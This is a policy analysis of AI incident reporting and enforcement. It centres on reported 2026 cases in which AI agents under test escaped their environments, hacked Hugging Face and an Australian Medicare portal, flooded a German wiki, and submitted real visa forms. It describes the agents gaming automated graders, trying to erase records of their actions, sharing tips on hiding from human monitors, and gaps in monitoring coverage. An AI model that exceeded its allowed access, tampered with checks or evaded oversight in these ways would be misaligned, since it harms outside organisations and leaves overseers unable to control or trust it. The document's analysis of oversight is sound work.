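The British approach addresses the problem of many hands by requiring one company to accept responsibility for the driving before the vehicle can use the road. Even if that company bought its vision software from someone else, it must still answer to the regulator. The Act also makes it a crime for the authorised entity or the operator to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame.

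### Reporting harm from medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a manufacturer to report within 30 days if its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. This second duty covers some near misses, so it is broader than both the crash-reporting order and Article 73. The manufacturer must report within five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

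Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. They do not have to report malfunctions. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes reports in its MAUDE database.

Boris Babic and co-authors examined those reports in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025). They looked at 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023 and found 943 linked reports. Fewer than five products accounted for nearly all of the reports, so hundreds of devices had none. The database cannot show whether those devices had worked almost perfectly for years or had faults that went unnoticed or unreported. Many of the reports also lacked basic information about the event. Babic and co-authors concluded that the system was inadequate for judging whether AI devices are safe and effective.

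*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. There were 182 recalls, affecting 60 of the devices (about 6%). The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement (109 recalls). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation on record.

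These early recalls suggest that problems appear soon after hospitals start using a device, and that more testing on patients beforehand might have caught some of them. The study cannot prove this, because devices with and without validation differ in other ways. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may have been worse, or their devices may have been used more widely. Knowing how many patients each device has assessed would help settle this, as mileage would for robotaxis, but the recall data do not include that number.

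### A wrong prediction is not a broken device

The FDA's system suits failures such as an infusion pump delivering ten times the right dose. A nurse can see that something went wrong, the hospital can send the pump back, and an engineer can find the broken part. The rules define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended.

Suppose a hospital uses software that is specified to find 90% of strokes on brain scans. When the software misses a stroke, it may still be working as specified, because it is expected to miss one in ten. If the hospital has 20 stroke patients a month, it can expect two misses a month. If it then installs a new scanner that produces slightly different images, and the software's detection rate falls to 80%, it can expect four. But even at 90%, it would see four or more misses in about one month in eight, so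 a single month with four misses is weak evidence that the detection rate has fallen.

No individual report would describe this fault, because it is a change in a rate. Babic and co-authors raise the same difficulty with drift, such as a change in a hospital's patients. A doctor also makes the final diagnosis, so a missed stroke may be recorded as the doctor's mistake. The doctor may never learn of the miss if another hospital later diagnoses the patient.

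Regular performance reports would suit this kind of fault better. Every quarter, a manufacturer could report, for each software version and type of scanner, how many scans the software had read, how many strokes doctors later confirmed, and how many of those the software had flagged. The main obstacle is the cost of finding out what happened to the patients. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use.

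### Aviation's confidential reports

People who want AI companies to share reports of near misses most often point to aviation. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the airline whose plane later crashed.

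The Aviation Safety Reporting System, set up in 1976, was designed to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and publishes what it learns. NASA cannot punish anyone. The aviation regulator can, but it generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

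AI companies lack most of these conditions. No neutral body has comparable trust or technical knowledge, and no regulator offers a similar waiver. Engineers at AI companies have no personal licence to protect, so they don't gain directly from reporting as pilots do, and they may break a confidentiality agreement by doing it. Pilots also largely agree on what a near miss is. For the CV tool, it could mean an unfair score that a recruiter happened to overrule, which might occur hundreds of times a day.

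But many AI suppliers build on the same model, just as many airlines flew the same approach to Dulles. The aviation system was useful partly because airlines had that in common.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The rule on notice is the simplest to copy. If a credible allegation started the deadline for reporting on the CV tool, the supplier would gain nothing by investigating slowly. But allegations are a harder trigger to use than air bag deployments, which are easy to verify, because almost any rejected applicant could allege an unfair score. Regulators could instead use events that are as easy to verify, such as a supplier switching off its ranking, going back to an older model, or finding that the scores of its fixed test CVs have changed by more than a set amount.

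Faults in other AI systems can also be measured against use. Suppliers of CV tools know how many CVs they score, and developers know how many requests they process for hosted models. If one supplier reported 30 faults in 10 million CVs and another reported 5 in 500,000, the second supplier's fault rate would be more than three times as high. Suppliers that look less hard for faults would still report lower rates, just as carmakers with poor data report fewer crashes, so an authority would need to check how each supplier searches.

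Developers of general-purpose models have less control over their products than robotaxi companies do. Waymo owned every car in its school-bus recall and could update them all. The developer of a general-purpose model is more like the maker of a Level 2 driver-assistance system, whose customers own the cars and may never tell it about a crash. Developers have even less control over models that users can download.

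There is also no good benchmark for most uses of general-purpose AI. Police had recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, so researchers could calculate that Waymo's cars crash 68% less often. Nobody has kept similar records of how often human recruiters wrongly reject good applicants. An employer could build a small benchmark by having several recruiters score the same CVs without seeing an AI tool's ranking, but the result would apply only to that kind of job. A developer whose model has thousands of uses cannot do this for each one, so suppliers and deployers will have to do most of this measuring.

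## The AI agent incidents of 2026

Developers have the most control over a model while it is still on their own computers. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that agents in training or testing had used or entered other organisations' systems in ways nobody intended. No supplier or deployer shared responsibility for these agents. The affected organisations were outsiders, like the applicants in the hiring example.

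### Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their test environment and broke into the hosting site Hugging Face. The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, both against the rules |
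| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | Another alert leads staff to take a compromised internal service offline. Tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
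| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

OpenAI therefore had about six weeks to act between the first sighting and the intrusion, two of them after the June alert. The staff who responded in June knew that agents were passing messages to one another, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the messages or understand why they mattered. This is the problem of many hands inside a single company. A rule sending such alerts to one named person might have solved it. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

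The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI uses automated monitors to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Before July, the monitors covered many of OpenAI's large training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the intrusion. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The tests also ran without the automatic review of agents' actions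 that protects OpenAI's customers. When OpenAI later applied that review to some of the agents' records, the review flagged many dangerous actions.

OpenAI had a reason to switch off some safeguards. The test measured how well the models could hack, and a filter that blocks hacking would have hidden this. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only watches and alerts staff.

The estimate of "more than a day" is probably generous. OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so it was testing them on a case it already understood. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary from the think tank Centre for European Policy, points out that recognising a suspicious passage afterwards is much easier than picking it out while millions of runs are in progress. The monitor for garbled CVs had the same difficulty, since most of its alerts were false. Paging the security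 team also helps only if somebody then stops the work, and nobody did on 27 June. OpenAI's later rule on pausing within 30 minutes addresses that failure.

### What outsiders could investigate

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. They could talk to staff and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

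The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July. According to the copy of the report's opening published by beSpacific (2026), the investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators could therefore study why the agents attacked, but not why staff let the tests continue after the June alert. Only OpenAI has answered the second question, which matters more for accountability.

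Even this short investigation corrected press reports that the agents had tried to steal the answers to the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without doing the work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. METR thanked OpenAI for the access and called it an excellent precedent. But OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents, so outsiders cannot judge how far those instructions encouraged the behaviour.

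### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents also took over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents made about 15,000 edits in roughly two months. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents shared tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

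A volunteer moderator noticed the activity on 2 June and began deleting what looked like spam. According to Willison's summary, the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst in early July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut them down, although their tasks may have ended. Outside researchers known as the Nightingale collective uncovered the activity in late August and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day.

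Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* recounts that Reuters had found OpenAI knew about the wiki weeks earlier. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". This is a poor reason not to disclose it, because a second similar case gives a regulator evidence that the first was not a freak event, much as a cluster of similar crashes gives NHTSA evidence that a car may have a defect. Fortune (2026) reported that within days outsiders had found signs of the agents on 12 more websites.

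### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a timeline compiled from press reports and OpenAI's statements, counts four affected government systems.

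OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, while reviewing old activity because of the Hugging Face case. It told the government on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI later said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The government was slow too. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read OpenAI's email on 11 September, told the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, 98 days after it happened. OpenAI took about 58 of those days to notice the breach and 26 to write the email, and the government took the remaining 14. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that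 show the government's delays.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. On 18 September, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a hacking test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

Anthropic disclosed another case in October. It had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the department processed none of them and that Anthropic itself informed the government.

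| Incident | Who noticed or disclosed it | When | Whom the developer told | Reporting duty under AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the attack, and OpenAI then found its own role | OpenAI found its role a week after the intrusion ended | Hugging Face, the public and the EU | None in California, according to state officials; disputed in the EU |
| German wiki | A moderator saw spam, and researchers identified the agents | Moderator: 9 days after the first posts on the wiki. Researchers: about 3 months | The EU, on an undisclosed date, and the public after the researchers published | Unclear in the EU |
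| Medicare portal | OpenAI | About 8 weeks after the breach | Services Australia, 84 days after the breach | No EU or US state AI law required notice to Australia |
| Tests at Anthropic and Meta | The developers disclosed them | In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack | The public | None in California, according to press reports; disputed in the EU |
| Visa applications | Anthropic disclosed them | October, after filings in May and August | The US government and the public | None that clearly applies |

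No authority discovered any of these incidents. In the Medicare case, the longest delay came before the developer noticed anything, so a reporting deadline that starts on discovery would not have shortened it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* criticizes EU law for the same weakness, that it relies on the developer to notice first.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act and the American state laws require developers to report incidents to authorities, but do not require them to tell the organisation whose systems an agent has entered. Hugging Face heard from OpenAI within a day of the second July alert partly because both companies were already investigating, whereas Services Australia did not know there was anything to investigate.

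### Testing the Californian definition

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply California's definition of a critical safety incident to the Hugging Face case. Only the category on deception by a model could fit, because the other three require kinds of actual harm that did not occur. The deception category has three elements, all of which must be present.

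In July, Arnold and Llerena considered it arguable whether the agents had used deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they might only have been using every available means to finish the task, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to hide it. OpenAI's technical report has since strengthened the evidence. It describes agents that tried to erase or alter records of their actions so that automated graders would accept their answers. The attempts failed, and OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to mislead human reviewers. OpenAI could also argue that a grader only marks a test and is not one of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

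**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** This element is probably satisfied. The incident happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking skill on set tasks, not to find out whether agents would deceive their developer or attack a real company.

**In a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest element to satisfy. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the incident fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute. Arnold and Llerena add that better hacking skills raise the possible harm, but so do most improvements in AI. However, OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, and a regulator could cite that against the company.

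California's officials concluded that the incident did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI. The conclusion is defensible, and similar conclusions are likely in other cases because the definition requires all three elements to be present. If a company's lawyers think each element is 60% likely to be present, and the elements are independent, the chance that all three are present is about 22%. The lawyers could therefore advise against reporting even though each element is more likely than not to be present.

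The wiki case is closer to meeting the element of deceiving the developer but further from meeting the element of catastrophe. Agents that swap tips on hiding from human monitors come closer to deceiving their developer than agents that try to fool a grader. But filling an abandoned website with notes is even further from a catastrophe than breaking into Hugging Face.

Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that a developer may need to investigate before it can tell whether these conditions hold, although a report is meant to start that investigation. OpenAI published its findings on the agents' deception five weeks after disclosing the incident, while California's deadline is 15 days from discovery. The required report is also too short to have revealed the missed warnings in May and June.

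### Unreleased models under EU law

OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, so nobody has had to decide whether it was obliged to. That question will matter if a developer would rather not report an incident.

Küsters doubts that there was a duty to report the incident. The model that did most of the damage was unreleased, which makes the AI Act's exemption for research and testing (Article 2(8)) relevant. The reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies to developers of models already on the market. Küsters concludes that there is no clear channel for reporting such a case to the AI Office. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians take the opposite view of this incident.

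One argument for a duty is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent inside a real company's servers is plainly in the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the Act cannot be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out. But the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI had planned to keep its agents inside the laboratory.

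Even if the exemption does not apply, a model may have to be on the market before Article 55 covers it. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption is as broad as some fear.

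The Hugging Face case also involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. Agents running on Sol repeated one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset. If Sol was on the market at the time, OpenAI had a duty covering at least that part of the incident. An incident caused only by an internal model would have no such link to a marketed product, and it could be more dangerous, since developers' internal models are often their most capable.

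The exemption is probably best read as ending when an agent affects outside systems, because legislators had little reason to put research ahead of people who never agreed to take part in it. But the text is unclear enough that a developer could contest a fine with some hope of success. Küsters suggests that the Commission clarify this through the Code of Practice or guidance on Article 55, which would be much quicker than amending the Act.

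The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report about the wiki but will not say when. The date matters because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay". The Next Web notes that it is also unclear which of the Code's deadlines would apply, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. A Commission spokesperson said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, according to Uuk.

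### Proposals to widen reporting

Most proposals would require a report before anyone is hurt. Arnold and Llerena would make theft of a model and loss of control reportable even if they cause no harm. Other events would be reportable if the information is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Unexpected behaviour, advanced skills in biology or hacking, and failed safeguards would be good candidates.

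Under that test, OpenAI might have had to report in late May, when an agent reached the internet against the rules. Preparing a report would have made the information less likely to stay with one team, even if an official understood the danger no better than OpenAI's staff did.

GovAI also wants developers to report near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena explain that internal use is especially important because a developer is usually the first to use its most capable models, and may run them with fewer safeguards than customers get. If companies keep their best models to themselves for longer, governments will know less and less about what those models can do.

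OpenAI has asked for a version of the same change. In August it called on California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models in training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

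That definition would cover Hugging Face and probably the Medicare portal. The word "could" would also bring in some near misses. But the definition would leave out the wiki, which anyone could edit, and the visa applications, which went through a public form. OpenAI's proposal would therefore improve the law but leave out the incident that the company had chosen not to disclose. Because developers can report only the incidents they notice, the monitoring requirement may be the proposal's most valuable part.

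Other proposals concern what happens after a report. Before it examined the Hugging Face case, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. To test a suspected cause, they could remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. They would then judge whether the developer's planned fix deals with the cause. METR could not make that judgement in its August investigation because it had no mandate to assess OpenAI's planned remedies.

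Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as passenger flights. GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also wants rules on which data developers must preserve, checks that they carry out their fixes, and more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something. In July, OpenAI confirmed the link partly because it found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. If the agents had used different credentials, Hugging Face might have waited longer to learn who had attacked it.

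Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. These records would resolve many open questions, including what instructions OpenAI gave its agents. They would also contain working attack methods and other people's credentials, so developers should give the full version only to investigators and publish an edited one.

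The US government has so far relied on demands and advice. In October the White House's new AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided what, when and how to report.

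*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November) reported that Australia is also planning tougher rules. A 72-hour deadline like the EU's for data breaches would have required OpenAI to give notice by about 18 August, more than three weeks before it sent its email. Australia would also need a contact point staffed around the clock, because its agencies took four days to pass the email to the cybersecurity experts.

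### Cost and over-reporting

The main objection to wider reporting is that it would produce too many reports. Models in training try to cheat often, and most attempts harm nobody. OpenAI reviewed millions of runs after the Hugging Face incident. If one in 10,000 runs contained a reportable attempt, 3 million runs would produce 300 reports from one company, more than a small state office could read carefully.

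Wei and Heim observed that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what counts as an AI incident. Including near misses makes defining one harder, because someone has to judge what could have happened. A workable threshold for agents would be reaching a system outside the company or getting past a control meant to contain them. Such events appear to be rare enough for regulators to handle. In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions, and not all would meet the threshold.

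The burden of reporting is a weaker objection to a first notice than to a full report. Engineers who are shutting down agents should not have to spend the day writing to officials. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple first notice and a full account after the emergency, with periodic summaries for less urgent matters. They think many events like the Hugging Face breach could be reported on relaxed deadlines. That seems right for the analysis of causes but too lenient for the notice, because the victim may still be under attack or using passwords that were stolen.

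OpenAI's explanation for the Medicare delay shows how waiting for a complete account can delay a warning. Preliminary findings may be wrong, and a mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time. But an agency that learns in August that someone may have entered its server can check the logs while it still has them.

Wider duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a law requires companies to report problems they find in risk assessments, but sets no minimum standard for those assessments, a company can avoid reporting by doing a superficial assessment. Arnold and Llerena would therefore pair reporting duties with minimum requirements, and let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that careful companies do not suffer for finding more problems. GovAI proposes trialling safe harbours to protect companies that report early and candidly. Regulators would have to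 limit that protection so that a company could not escape the consequences of a serious failure by reporting it quickly.

Independent investigations would be the greatest burden. METR accepts that a full one could take weeks or months, and it would give outsiders access to training data that developers regard as valuable secrets. Three people working for two months would do about 120 days of work, compared with at most 18 for the August investigation. That is small compared with the disruption to OpenAI, which included a two-week pause in some of its most important training. Investigating 300 minor reports a year this thoroughly would be absurd, so the law would have to reserve full investigations for the few incidents in which an agent harms outsiders or a developer loses control of it.

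## Enforcement by regulators and attorneys general

METR could investigate OpenAI's agents only as far as OpenAI allowed, but a regulator can require a company to hand over records. The European Commission gained that power over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it in November.

### The AI Office's powers

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only ask them to cooperate. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, describes the Office's current powers as significant, and they become more intrusive step by step.

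| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers about a model | It needs them to check compliance |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary | The documents are not enough, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Demand measures (Article 93) | Require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk | For risk reduction, an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
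| Restrict the market (Article 93) | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The Commission can fine a developer without going through every step. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is a separate offence. Giving a misleading answer and denying access for an evaluation are also separate offences, and the 3% cap applies to all three. A developer can therefore owe a large fine even if its model turns out to be safe. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

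In practice, the AI Office starts with technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission calls these its "first tool of choice" and expected to intensify them after August. They let engineers on both sides settle questions that would become legal disputes if raised in a formal letter. But they depend on companies' goodwill. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, even the summary of training data that the Act requires (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The formal powers matter most for the larger companies, because their models are the most likely to carry systemic risk.

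### What the AI Office has done with them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Some news reports give the date as 1 September, but the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had already described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August.

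Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor how models are used after release. The Commission sent these questions to some developers of the most advanced models, but not all, because it had already been in close contact with a few. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Many of them had never published the required summary of training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

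The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. A company can therefore delay its answer for some time before it risks a fine.

The Commission sharpened its language after the German wiki incident. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their house in order. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

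In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

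In November, according to Uuk, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If they are, OpenAI's improved monitors may not keep working, because they depend on reading a model's reasoning.

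All the steps made public by early December, more than four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, were requests for information. There is a good legal reason to gather evidence first, although the pace looks slow for an incident that OpenAI itself called a warning shot. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the cases as a test of the Act's limits, since lawyers disagree about whether it covers models still in testing. If the Commission fined OpenAI and the Court of Justice then ruled that the Act did not apply, every developer would learn that its internal testing was outside the AI Office's authority. The Commission could reduce that risk by starting with the part of the incident that involved GPT-5.6 Sol, if Sol was already on the market.

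### National authorities

National market surveillance authorities will supervise the CV tool and the employers that use it when the high-risk rules start in December 2027. The AI Office has no general power over either. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out the exceptions: the AI Office supervises systems whose supplier also developed the model and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers systems that EU institutions use.

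National authorities will be able to demand a high-risk system's documentation and the data used to train and test it. They will also be able to demand its source code if they need it to assess the system and other ways of checking have failed. For the parental-leave fault, though, the French authority would mostly need the logs and the old version of the model, which only the developer may have kept.

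The fines are similar to those for developers but are capped differently for small companies. Suppliers and deployers face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the high-risk rules, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority. The cap is the higher of the two figures for most companies, but the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A software company with a turnover of €2 million could therefore owe at most €60,000 for breaching the high-risk rules, while an employer with a turnover of €1 billion could owe up to €30 million for breaching its own duties.

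National authorities can already enforce some rules. A feature that reads applicants' emotions in video interviews could lead to a fine under the rules on prohibited practices. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Failing to tell applicants that they are talking to a chatbot carries a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

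Leaving enforcement for most systems to member states brings the authorities closer to the people affected. A nurse who is turned down for a job in Lyon can complain in French to an office that knows French hiring law. However, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) warns that the Act's largely decentralised approach could lead to uneven enforcement. If one country has 50 inspectors and another has two, a supplier with customers in both will worry mainly about the first. By the summer, only a handful of countries had even notified their contact points.

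The AI Office has opened three reporting channels: one for complaints about systems it supervises, one for whistleblowers, and one for companies that build on general-purpose models. The third is the most useful to our software company, which can use it to report in confidence that a developer is withholding information the Act requires. The company may still hesitate, because it needs the developer's model to stay in business, and the developer might easily trace a complaint about one missing document on one model.

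### State attorneys general

Under the American state laws on frontier models, the main enforcer is the state's attorney general, an official who can sue on behalf of the public. California's SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek its penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. New York's cap will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's law rules out private lawsuits, so a company whose servers an agent had damaged could not sue under it. (Such a company may still have a claim under ordinary liability law.)

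Leaving enforcement to one official prevents many weak lawsuits over technical breaches, such as publishing a framework a week late. But the law goes unenforced if that official is too busy, lacks experts or is unwilling to upset a large local employer.

The laws partly make up for this by helping the attorney general find out about violations. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to those who use it. The protection would have covered the OpenAI team that saw an agent reach the internet in late May. It would not cover an engineer in another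 department who saw the same messages, because SB 53 limits these rights to staff with safety duties. California's general whistleblower law may help that engineer.

From 2028 Illinois will also require annual independent audits, which California and New York do not. An auditor could compare a developer's published framework with what its staff did during the year, which no outsider can do from published documents. An annual audit would probably have found that OpenAI's monitors did not cover its hacking tests, but it might not have done so in time, since the tests and the break-in were only weeks apart. Auditors also depend on the companies that pay them, a conflict familiar from financial accounting, so the value of the audits will depend largely on who sets the standards and checks the auditors' work.

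### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in late summer. At the end of September, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

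The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, but not SB 53. One is Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is Section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials ask a court to end a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a large part of the community. California officials have used nuisance law against polluters and makers of lead paint.

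Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in an environment with known weaknesses, and missed or ignored signs that they had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

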